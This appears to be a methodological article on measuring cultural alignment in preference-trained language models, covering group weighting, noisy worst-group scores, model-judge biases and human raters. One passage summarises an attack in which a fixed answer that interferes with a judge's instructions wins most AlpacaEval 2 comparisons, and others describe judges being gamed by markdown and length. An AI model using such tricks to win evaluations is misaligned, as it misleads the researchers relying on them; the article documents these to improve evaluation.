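| Nigeria | 572 | 52 | 53 | +1 |
| Egypt | 570 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| India | 376 | 58 | 55 | −3 |
| China | 309 | 60 | 56 | −4 |
| Japan | 712 | 56 | 59 | +3 |

Whether the training helped depends on the summary:

| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over questions | 54.5 | 54.9 |
| Average over countries | 55.2 | 54.8 |
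| Lowest country score | 50 | 51 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 10 | 8 |

The average over questions rises because Japan has more than twice as many questions as China. The average over countries falls because it counts all five countries equally. Weighting by population would give a loss of nearly 3 points, since most of the people live in India and China.

Wu and Bodhwani say that no weighting is right for every purpose and that the choice should depend on the claim. Equal weights make sense for a claim that a method treats countries evenly, while population weights are better for a claim about the typical person. Weighting by question count is hard to defend for either claim, because the counts mostly reflect which questions happened to be available. Equal weights also have a weakness, because splitting one group into two doubles its influence.

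The lowest score shows how the worst-off group is doing, and here it improves. It doesn't reflect China's 4-point fall because China started with the highest score. So a paper needs to report the largest loss as well as the lowest score. The paper should also give the share of groups that got worse, here two out of five, although that share doesn't show how much they lost.

The gap between groups narrows here partly because the best-served country's score fell. A useful way to compare groups across models is to subtract each model's overall score from the group's score, as *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) does for European survey respondents. Ten models in that study had overall scores from 0.581 to 0.745, but they were similar in which groups they matched better or worse. These relative scores can't show whether every group's score fell together, so the original scores have to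 appear beside them.

### A country is also an average

Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tested whether Indians from different regions give the same answers about everyday life. They put 611 questions, such as what people usually give to new parents, to five people from each of five regions. They counted a region as agreeing on a question if at least four of its five people gave the same answer.

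Each of the five regions had its own agreed answer to the same 132 questions, and all five answers matched on 52 of them (39.4%). The paper's summary calls this 39.4% of questions, which sounds like a share of the whole test. The matching rule was also strict, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers about fabrics for celebrations. Any two regions agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions that both had answered, so the regions share a good deal of culture but also have real differences.

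Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then answered questions that named a region. Only 13.4% to 20.9% of their answers were fully correct. With half credit for partly correct answers, the scores were 49.5% to 52.6%. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude, the fault in 89 was unnecessary detail, so the low scores partly reflect long-windedness.

The share of fully correct answers differed by only 3 to 5 points between regions. Looking only at accuracy by region would have revealed little bias. A second test measured default behaviour with 79 questions on which at least three regions had different answers. The models saw the answers without being told which region each came from. With no preference, they would have picked each region's answer about 20% of the time.

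| Region | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Central | 24.7% to 28.8% |
| North | 22.4% to 26.1% |
| South | 16.6% to 19.9% |
| East | 13.3% to 18.9% |
| West | 12.9% to 17.7% |

Every model favoured Central and North India. The largest excess, about 9 points, equals only seven of the 79 questions, so another set of questions might give a rather different figure. The 20% benchmark also weights the regions equally, and one based on population would be different.

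### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all preference pairs, so a group with more pairs has more influence. Ramesh and colleagues minimize the loss of the worst-off group instead:

loss = the largest of loss₁, loss₂, …, loss_K

Here loss₁ is the average loss on the first group's pairs, and so on for all K groups. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups whose losses have been high. (Its name, GRPO, also belongs to an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.)

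The team tried this on Gemma-2B with survey answers from the five countries in the table above, using a version based on IPO, a relative of DPO. Over five seeds, the worst-served country had a lower loss and higher accuracy than with ordinary IPO, and the countries' losses were closer together. The prompts named the group, so these results are evidence about steerability, not default behaviour. The preferred answer in each pair was the most popular one in that country, so the training did nothing for minorities within a country.

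Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps little when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. The method can also lower average performance. A simpler alternative, and a sensible control for any method of this kind, is to give each pair from a small group more weight. In simulations, this helped when the groups differed in size, but it could not help groups of equal size with different preferences.

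Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared three ways of combining rewards from different groups: taking the average, using only the lowest reward, and adjusting the weights during training. Their adjustable weights are

weight of group g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ exp((1 − h_j)/0.1)

where h_g is a running average of the group's past rewards and the sum covers all groups. If two groups have past rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, the second gets 73% of the weight.

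When models predicted how people in different countries would answer survey questions, APPA had the highest average score and the highest worst-country score for all three models tested. For Gemma-2-2B, the average was 0.861 out of 1 and the worst-country score was 0.843. Training on the lowest reward alone gave lower scores, even for the worst-scoring country.

The results for American demographic groups were more mixed. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, lowest-reward training had the better average (0.823 against 0.780). When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the answers, lowest-reward training had a slightly better worst-group score (0.294 against 0.285) but a much lower average (0.434 against 0.499).

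The test used by Srewa and colleagues has a bigger problem. The same model that predicted each group's opinions supplied both the training rewards and the "correct" answers for the test. If its predictions for a group were wrong, the final models could learn the same errors and score well for them. Ruling this out would require scoring the final models against actual survey answers.

Every group also judged the same answer from the model. In the two-group example, the fairest single answer is to choose A half the time, which is off by 0.3 for both groups. A model can therefore get a high worst-group score by giving a good compromise that represents no group especially well.

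### When the worst group is only unlucky

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% in each of 20 countries, and the test has 100 questions per country. Chance alone gives each country's score a standard deviation of 4.9 points. On average, the lowest score will be about 51% and the highest about 69%, an 18-point gap even though the model is equally accurate in every country. With 1,000 questions per country, the gap would still be about 6 points.

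The share of groups that got worse has the same problem. If training makes no real difference anywhere, about half the countries will still seem to get worse.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual measures of disparity are too high on average, especially when some groups are small. For the variance, the size of the error is known:

expected variance between measured scores = true variance + average variance due to noise

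In the 20-country example, the noise variance is 4.9², or about 24. If the measured scores had a standard deviation of 7 points, their variance would be 49. Subtracting 24 leaves 25, so the real differences would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. In one real dataset, differences between groups were no longer significant after Lum and colleagues corrected for noise. Their full correction also allows for the extra noise from resampling the data to estimate uncertainty.

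There is no equally simple formula for the worst group. One remedy is to identify the worst group using half of the questions, then report its score on the other half. A group that scored lowest only by chance will usually score higher on the second half.

Results get noisier as the groups get smaller. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical dataset of 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and only six are Hispanic women over 80.

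Small samples can also produce false differences. For example, people in every Indian region might split 70% to 30% between the same two answers to each question. With five people per region and the four-out-of-five rule, about a quarter of the questions with an agreed answer in all five regions would then show a regional difference by chance. The study found differences on 61%. More evenly split questions would produce more false differences, but they would rarely get an agreed answer in every region. Chance could therefore explain some of the result, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

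### Partial pooling and minimum group sizes

For a small group, the group's own score is noisy, while the overall average ignores anything distinctive about the group. Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate = w · group score + (1 − w) · overall score

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the true variance between groups, σ² is the variance of individual results, and n is the number of results for the group. The estimate for a larger group depends more on that group's own score.

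Suppose the overall score is 60%, the groups' real scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and one group scores 40%. With 25 questions, w (the weight on the group's own score) is 0.21, and the estimate for that group is about 56%. With 400 questions, w is 0.81 and the estimate is about 44%.

Herlihy and colleagues tested several methods of this kind by repeatedly drawing 5,000 cases from a much larger set of hospital records, for which they could calculate the right answer. The methods were far more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also uses results from groups that share a characteristic, so an estimate for older women can use results for older people and for women, as well as the overall average.

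Pooling can hide a small group that is badly served. In the example with 25 questions, it turns a 20-point shortfall into a 4-point one. But real differences can remain after pooling. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) used a multilevel model, which pools in this way, to study physics students who are usually grouped together as Asian. Estimated average scores before the course still ranged from 35.1% to 50.9% across 19 subgroups. A results table should give each group's raw score, pooled estimate and size, so that readers can see how much pooling changed the score.

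The minimum group size depends on the test. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard deviation due to chance is 5 percentage points with 96 questions and 2 with 600. The number of people matters too. The India study has hundreds of questions per region, but its data on each region come from five people, all recruited through the same online platform.

Researchers should choose the groups and the minimum group size before they see the results. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest comparing coarse and fine divisions on the same questions, to check whether the finer groups add real information. If a group is too small, researchers should keep its row in the table and note that there is too little data to draw a conclusion. Herlihy and colleagues warn against treating wide, overlapping error ranges as proof of equal performance, and Lum and colleagues note that dropping small groups can further marginalize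 the people in them.

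## Check the model judge for bias

Breaking down a win rate by country or language won't help if the model judge is biased. To produce a win rate, a researcher shows the judge a prompt and two answers, labelled A and B, and asks it to choose A, B or a tie. A win for the new method counts as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0, and the win rate is the average over all prompts. How the researcher treats ties changes the result slightly. For example, 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses give a win rate of 55%, or 57% if the researcher drops the ties.

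### How judging errors become a lead

Suppose careful human raters would prefer the new method's answer in a share p of the comparisons. Let a be the share of true losses that the judge credits as wins, and b the share of true wins that it misses. Leaving ties aside,

measured win rate = p · (1 − b) + (1 − p) · a

If p is 50%, a is 20% and b is 10%, the measured win rate is 0.45 + 0.10, or 55%. Two equally good methods now seem to be 5 points apart from an even split. Solving for p gives the correction:

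true win rate = (measured win rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here that is (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 50% again. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The distortion changes with the true win rate. This judge would turn a true 40% into 48% and a true 80% into 76%. If both error rates were 20%, a true 50% would stay at 50% and a true 60% would shrink to 56%. A judge that errs equally often against each method therefore understates a lead, but one whose errors favour one method can show a lead when the methods are tied.

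The formula assumes that the human labels are right and that a + b is below 1. It also assumes that the error rates come from comparisons between the same two models, with the same kinds of prompts and in the same language as the test.

This correction also needs many human labels. If the judge scores 1,000 prompts and its error rates are estimated from 200 human-labelled ones, half of them wins, the corrected win rate has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 4.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone. A simpler correction measures how far the judge overstates the win rate on the labelled prompts and subtracts that from its win rate on the rest. With a random sample of labelled prompts, this lowers the standard error to about 3.1 points, so a judge that errs this often still adds very little to 200 human labels.

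### How large the biases are

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured several biases with pairs of answers that deserve a tie. In some pairs, the two answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown (headings, bold text and bullet points). In others, one answer was about 2.8 times as long but added no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts that favored the markdown or longer answer minus the share that favored the other one, so 0 means no preference.

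| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

If ties count as half a win, a score of s corresponds to a win rate of (1 + s)/2. Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore give markdown an 88% win rate over the same words in plain prose. Two human annotators also preferred markdown, but only 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, whereas every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

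The length column is less certain because it rests on 50 pairs per judge. That can give a standard error of up to 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers may be chance. All five judges preferred a complete answer to one cut off at 40% of its length in 88% to 100% of cases, so they could detect useful extra length.

Preference training easily changes most of these features, as Geng and colleagues showed with headings. A method that picks up headings and bullet points from its training data could gain many points with four of these five judges without giving better answers.

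Order hardly mattered in this test, with scores of at most 0.04, but the two answers were identical, so a tie was the obvious verdict. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on real pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. When they moved the preferred answer from first place to second, 9.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, as did 25.4% of Kimi K2's and 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's.

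Zhou and colleagues tested 12 biases in 18 judges. For most of the biases, a model added an appealing feature, such as citations or a confident tone, to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. A second model then checked that the better answer was still better. Overall, the share of correct verdicts that the judges changed ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically to judge.

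Those percentages probably overstate the bias of the strongest judges. Claude changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones but also 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 correct verdicts to wrong ones and only 118 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy fell by 21.5 points, which looks much more like a real bias.

One of the 12 tests is directly relevant to claims about cultural bias. When the better answer began with a statement such as "I am black", judges changed 12.7% to 55.0% of their correct verdicts. This is an odd way for an assistant to begin an answer, so some judges may have marked it down as irrelevant. A control such as "I am tall" would have helped to distinguish a penalty for irrelevance from bias against the stated identity.

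A reward model's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to its bias. Two of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested agreed with people equally often on the original pairs (83.1% and 83.0%), but one changed 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the other changed 11.4%.

No fixed list of biases is likely to be complete. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for new ones. They had a model add a suspected feature to wrong answers, asked the judge to explain its mistakes, and had the first model propose new biases from the explanations. They found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including a preference for unusual information. Some of these will be due to chance, because the search kept any feature that raised the judge's error rate at all. But on a harder test they built with this method, four of five stronger judges did no better than guessing. This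 is a worst case, since the answers were designed to mislead, but training against a model judge is also a search for whatever the judge rewards.

### Win rates that shrank

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard became popular in 2023 and 2024, and a good deal of the evidence for DPO's successors comes from them. The original AlpacaEval had no correction for length. Version 2 has one, and it works in two steps. First, fit a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the difference in length as well as the difference between the models:

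P(judge prefers the new method) = σ(m + c · length difference)

(The real formula also accounts for each prompt's difficulty.) The corrected win rate is the win rate recalculated with the length difference set to zero. If m is 0 and c is 0.4, a method whose answers are one unit longer has a win rate of 60% before the correction and 50% after it.

Correcting for answer length can remove a large part of a result. It removed about half of the gain that Yang and colleagues reported for their cross-lingual method. The correction is sometimes unfair to the longer answer, because some prompts need more detail.

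Other gains did not appear on tests with exact answers. SimPO, for instance, gave Mistral 7B Instruct better chat scores than DPO did but a worse mathematics score. A model's answers can become nicer to read while its mathematics gets worse, so a chat win rate can't support a claim that a method preserves capabilities.

Correcting for length does not fix a model judge's other weaknesses. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues wrote one fixed answer whose text interfered with the judge's instructions, and submitted it for every prompt. It achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard. This was a deliberate attack, and no ordinary training method would produce such an answer.

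Practice has since improved. Arena-Hard's developers added a control for length and markdown, and careful comparisons, such as those by Geng and colleagues, report results from exactly scored tests alongside the length-corrected win rate. An uncorrected win rate from a single judge is now weak evidence, so older results of that kind are provisional.

### When the judge is related to the model it judges

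Models may also favour their own answers, or those of related models. In Soumik's tests, judges choosing between Gemini's and Claude's answers didn't consistently prefer those from their own model family. Such tests are hard to interpret because one model's answers may be better.

Recent models still have trouble judging their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tries models on tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The models also preferred their own output to human work that was better by Epoch's standard, so quality can't explain the preference. The finding doesn't show whether each model favoured its own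 output in particular or any output that resembles a model's.

Papers on alignment methods sometimes judge the result with the same model family that supplied the preference labels, a form of what researchers call preference leakage. This is more common than using a model to judge itself, which is rare. For example, OpenAI models supplied labels for Tülu 3 and are also the judges in AlpacaEval 2. If the labeling and judging models both rate a certain tone highly, training on the labels teaches that tone and the judge then rewards it.

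Suppose two methods are equally good, so the new one should win 50% of comparisons. If a judge unrelated to the labeller counts 15% of the new method's true losses as wins and 15% of its true wins as losses, the errors cancel and the measured win rate is still 50%. A judge from the labeller's model family might count 25% of the losses as wins and only 5% of the wins as losses, because the new method has learned what that family likes. The measured win rate would then be 60%.

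You can detect this bias by training two models with the same algorithm, one on labels from model family X and one on labels from family Y, and having a judge from each family compare them. If the X-trained model wins 58% of comparisons with X as judge and 46% with Y, the result depends heavily on the judge. The average, 52%, is a fair estimate only if both judges are equally biased towards the model trained on their own family's labels, so human labels are still better. A cheaper minimum is to use a judge from a family that supplied neither the labels nor the training answers.

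### Which corrections work

Soumik compared several ways of prompting a judge on 400 human-labeled pairs. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human label, with ties allowed.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Reasoning first | Reasoning, scoring criteria and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
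| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The full combination helped three of the judges and made almost no difference to the other two. Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, so judging all 805 AlpacaEval prompts this way would cost less than a dollar.

On a second test, LLMBar, running both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts disagreed lowered every judge's agreement with the right answer, by 11.1 points for GPT-4o. LLMBar pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one, and a tie counted as a mistake. Soumik therefore advises against swapping the order on tests of this kind. The problem matters much less for a win rate, where a tie counts as half a point. A judge that picks A in one order and B in the other would be right half the time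 if the order were random, so a tie gives the same average score with less noise.

None of these prompts removed the bias toward markdown. Prompting the judge to reason first reduced Claude's score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, so most of the bias remained. No prompt reliably reduced length bias either. Soumik recommends putting both answers into the same format before the judge sees them, which is easy to do by removing the markdown.

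A more ambitious correction is to learn the judge's errors from human labels. *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) proposes that the judge's stated confidence in an answer should match how often people prefer that answer, both overall and within groups of comparisons, such as those where the first answer is longer. The method, CallM, searches for groups where the confidence doesn't match people's preferences and adjusts it there. It can find some groups that nobody has specified in advance, using a numerical representation of how the two answers differ.

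Across five datasets, CallM reduced the judge's error linked to order by a median of 64%, to length by 60% and to model family by 46%. The simpler methods included averaging over both orders and the kind of length control that AlpacaEval 2 uses, and the best of them reduced these errors by 36%, 22% and 31%. CallM also raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 points on average.

The comparison favours CallM somewhat because most of the simpler methods use no human labels. But CallM also beat standard calibration methods that used the same labels. Its larger weakness is that it needs a lot of labelled data. On a dataset with 73,900 comparisons, its error linked to length was 5.6%, against 19.2% for the next best method. On one with 709, its error linked to order was still 13.4%. Few researchers will have tens of thousands of human labels in Amharic. The method also corrects the judge towards the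 preferences of whoever supplied the labels, so it won't remove a bias towards long answers if those people share it.

### A judge that works in English

To test judges across languages, Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same answers in different languages, 25 in all over five tasks. A reliable judge should give the same verdict whatever the language. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

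κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fu and Liu report an average of about 0.3, but their own results average 0.24 for verdicts of correct or incorrect and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

That sounds dreadful, but kappa is hard to interpret here. Every answer was a correct reference answer, so a good judge accepts nearly all of them, and nearly all its verdicts would then agree by chance anyway. The published figures make it possible to work back to the actual agreement between languages:

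| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Agreement by chance | Actual agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading comprehension | 97.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 54.8% | 79.3% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 64.3% | 54.1% | 58.6% | 0.10 |

GPT-3.5 has a low kappa but gives the same verdict in two languages 96% of the time. GPT-4o has the highest kappa in the study but gives the same verdict less often. Only Llama's result is bad. It rejected more than a third of the correct solutions, and which ones it rejected depended heavily on the language. Its verdicts on mathematics in English and Telugu agreed barely better than chance.

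Fu and Liu suggest taking a majority vote of three open models. They compare the vote with the worst of the three, which it usually beats. It was more consistent than the best of the three in only two of ten cases. A vote is therefore a useful safeguard for someone who doesn't know which judge is good in a language.

The test contained no wrong answers, so it can't show how often a judge accepts a bad one, which is the error that inflates a win rate. Some evidence suggests that this error gets worse where data is scarce. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. It also describes a study in which judges agreed less with people about answers that involved culturally specific detail.

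For example, suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good in both English and Swahili, so the new method should win 50% of comparisons in each language. In English, the judge counts 20% of the new method's true losses as wins and misses 10% of its true wins, which gives it a win rate of 55%. In Swahili, the judge misses the same 10% but counts 35% of the losses as wins, because it fails to detect clumsy answers. The win rate rises to 62.5%. The paper would report that its method helps Swahili speakers most, when the difference comes only from the judge's weaker Swahili.

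The review looked at 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but not always in every language it judged. One paper built a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no comparison with human or reference labels, and three of those used the judge on low-resource languages. One used a judge in 18 languages, including Yorùbá and Telugu, and treated its verdicts as correct.

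Fifteen of the 33 papers relied on a single family of model judges. The review covers one archive of language research up to November 2025, so practice elsewhere may be better or worse.

### A checking procedure

1. **Fix the judge before training.** Record its exact version, the prompt, the rule for ties and the limit on answer length.
2. **Run every comparison in both orders.** Count a disagreement as half a win, and report how often the verdicts disagree.
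3. **Control length and format.** Report the average length of each method's answers and the win rate with and without a length correction. Then strip the markdown from both answers and judge them again. If the lead disappears, it was a lead in formatting.
4. **Use at least two unrelated judges.** Neither should come from the family that supplied the labels, the training answers or the starting model. Report their results separately, because an average can hide a disagreement.
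5. **Add controls with a known result.** Two sets of answers from the same model should come out at about 50%. A fixed answer that ignores the question should lose almost every time. It also helps to have the baseline write longer answers with more headings, to see how many points that alone is worth.
6. **Validate the judge in every language.** Have speakers label a random sample of the actual comparisons (the choice of raters needs care of its own), estimate both error rates, and correct the win rate for that language. If the two error rates add up to nearly 1, the judge can barely tell wins from losses and no formula will rescue it. Use the human labels alone.
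7. **Use an exact test wherever one exists.** A program can check a mathematics answer in Swahili without having any opinion about its style.

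## Use human raters from the cultures concerned

Correcting a model judge requires human labels, and for a claim about culture, those labels have to come from people who know the culture. These raters are expensive and sometimes hard to find, so it helps to know when they are needed.

### When people have to do the rating

Exact scoring is enough when a program can recognize every right answer. A validated model judge may be enough when it compares an answer with something already written down. *The Culture Within* used two model judges to decide whether answers fitted documented norms, and three people checked 65 of the answers. It reports that the people agreed with each judge about 86% of the time, and 96% when the judge had accepted the answer. Most of the judges' errors were rejections of acceptable answers.

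Automated judges do worse when a question has several good answers. On *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many communities, they agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another. But they rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of plainly correct answers. Their agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.98 in Belarusian and Catalan to 0.65 in Swahili.

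Human raters are essential for judging whether something fits a community's way of life. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities and five model judges rated the same AI-generated picture stories about living with diabetes on a scale from 0 to 100. For the Luo stories, the judges' scores correlated with people's at 0.82 to 0.89. For the AmaXhosa stories, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the Xichangana stories, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher than people's. Each community had only about 40 stories and three or four raters, so the figures are rough, but a 35-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

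### Recruit, instruct and blind the raters

Nationality is weak evidence that someone knows a culture. Ochieng and colleagues chose raters who identified with the community, had lived in its region and regularly used its language. These raters had an hour's introduction, practised on 20 stories over a week, and discussed their disagreements before the actual rating began. The raters in *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) had shorter training, which consisted of a comprehension check, definitions, and three practice items with immediate feedback.

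The instructions given to raters should depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is about what people prefer, raters should give their own opinions, because a rater who tries to guess what "Kenyans" would like may report a stereotype. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues told raters to ignore what the company or other people might value. If the claim is about a norm, such as whether a letter is polite, raters need a definition and some examples.

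Raters shouldn't know which method wrote an answer:

- Label the answers A and B, and swap them at random for each rater.
- Remove model names and put both answers in the same format.
- Mix topics and methods at random, so that tired raters don't see one method more than another.
- Let raters choose "neither", because a forced choice between two bad answers still produces a winner.
- Keep the key away from whoever decides which ratings to exclude.

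### Tell disagreement from carelessness

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) traces disagreement between raters to poor task design, ambiguous texts and real differences in outlook. Discarding every rater who disagrees with the majority would remove the differences in outlook that a cultural study is meant to measure.

Attention tests should therefore have answers that people from every culture would agree on. In one test used by Zhang and colleagues, the prompt is a request for a school essay, and only one answer is an essay. The others are about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Over the whole project, the team removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks.

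It also helps to show each rater some pairs twice, in opposite orders, and to give raters in every country a shared set of pairs:

| Same person, second time | Two people, same country | Two people, different countries | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Disagree | a difference between cultures |
| Agree | Disagree | Disagree | personal differences within each country |
| Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | carelessness, or a task that is unclear |

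With enough data, a statistical model can partly separate unreliable ratings from genuine disagreements between groups. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces one that estimates how reliable each rater is while keeping those disagreements.

### Sixty raters in 12 countries

*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, October 2026) shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from a few raters per country. Sixty people, five in each of 12 countries, judged whether an AI system had shown behaviours such as political bias or stereotyping. Each person read 31 short scenes and answered "yes", "partially" or "no", which gave 1,860 labels. The scenes covered 11 questions of interpretation, such as whether helping with a practical task endorses the delusion behind it.

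Only one of the 11 questions had the same majority label in every country. On four others, the majority label was "yes" in some countries and "no" in others. Ayad and colleagues conclude that a judge built on one universal standard may miss cultural differences.

A lack of unanimity is weak evidence for that claim, which may still be true. Suppose there were no cultural difference, and 60% of people in every country would answer "yes" and 40% "no". A majority vote of five people would be "yes" 68% of the time, so 12 such votes would all agree only about 1% of the time. Each country's verdict on a question rested on about 14 labels from its five raters. Even with 15 independent votes per country, all 12 verdicts would agree only about 6% of the time.

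Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a separate set of scenes for each country, along with a reason for each possible answer, so differences in verdicts between countries may come from differences in the text. All the raters worked in English, including those in Egypt, France and Germany. A stronger test would give raters in every country some identical scenes, add others written by local people, and use more raters.

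How many more depends on how well they agree. *PainterBench* (2026), a drawing benchmark, uses a standard formula for the number of raters needed to bring the reliability of their average to 0.75:

k = 3 · (1 − ρ) / ρ

ρ is the correlation between two raters' scores. Ayad and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which treats "yes" versus "no" as a larger disagreement than "yes" versus "partially". Kappa was 0.54 in Nigeria, 0.10 in France and 0.28 overall. If kappa stands in for ρ, three raters are enough in Nigeria, but 27 are needed in France.

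The best model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a weighted kappa of 0.633 against the majority labels. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.631 and was much cheaper, so the team used it in the main experiment to score 13 models from 1 (behaviour absent) to 10 (strongly present). The judges did best in countries where the raters agreed with one another, so a low kappa elsewhere may reflect disagreement among the raters rather than errors by the judge.

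The most striking result is that Claude Sonnet 4.5's political bias score was 8.78 when the scenario had no cultural context but averaged 2.72 over the 12 cultures. Both figures come from the Gemini judge, not the 60 raters, and the 8.78 is an average of nine conversations. The topics changed as well as the culture. The scenarios without a country brought out the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while many of the others raised religion or colonial history.

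This was also the largest gap among 78 combinations of model and behaviour. The 95% range for the gap excludes zero in 14 of the 78, compared with about four expected by chance. So cultural context seems to change some scores, but a six-point change is far from typical.

### Who rates, and what they can choose

Two large datasets show how much the choice of raters and answers matters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants chatted with 21 models and rated up to four answers to each opening prompt.

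The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, a Llama model fell seven places among raters in Asia and a Mistral model rose seven places among raters in Africa. Some of this is noise, because even random groups of 100 people disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone in the United States. A model chosen by white participants suited the population as a whole better than one chosen by a representative group, but it suited non-white people worse. Even PRISM is limited, because all its participants spoke English and the sample still skewed white, Western and educated.

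Raters also can't choose an answer that nobody offers them. The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, addresses this problem. The team first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers that reflected different values. People's choices varied widely within each country, so five raters can hardly represent one. The two main value dimensions explained little of the variation between countries.

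The models' answers were much more alike. In English, the answers of 21 models matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking it to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

Varying the answers made a large difference to DPO training with labels favouring traditional values. When a model judge looked for those values, Llama 3.1 8B won 48.9% of comparisons with its original version after training on the independent answers, and 81.2% after training on the varied answers. The same judge had supplied the training labels, so the results show the effect of varying the answers, but not whether people would see the change.

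The dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in those five countries, and 66% of them are not in English. But the instructions were in English and raters had to know some English, which excluded many people. Raters over 55 needed help by video call to use the software, and the team could not balance the sample by education.

### What goes wrong with human ratings

Ayad and colleagues spent $2,362.50 on pilots and then $3,022.50 on their main set of labels, or about $1.63 per label. Repeating a study can be harder than paying for it. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, notes that another group of experts would produce different numbers, and that the original experts may no longer be available when a new model comes out.

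Careful rating also takes a long time, as the Norwegian fluency comparisons showed, and raters get tired. PRISM asked models to stay within 50 words, partly to avoid tiring its raters, so its ratings provide little evidence about long answers.

Human raters have some of the same weaknesses as model judges. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Bias doesn't fully explain this, because the lowest-rated models often gave answers that were too short. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites studies in which people overestimated the accuracy of assertive answers and preferred answers that agreed with their own views. A rater may well like a confident but wrong answer about tenancy law, so someone should check the facts separately.

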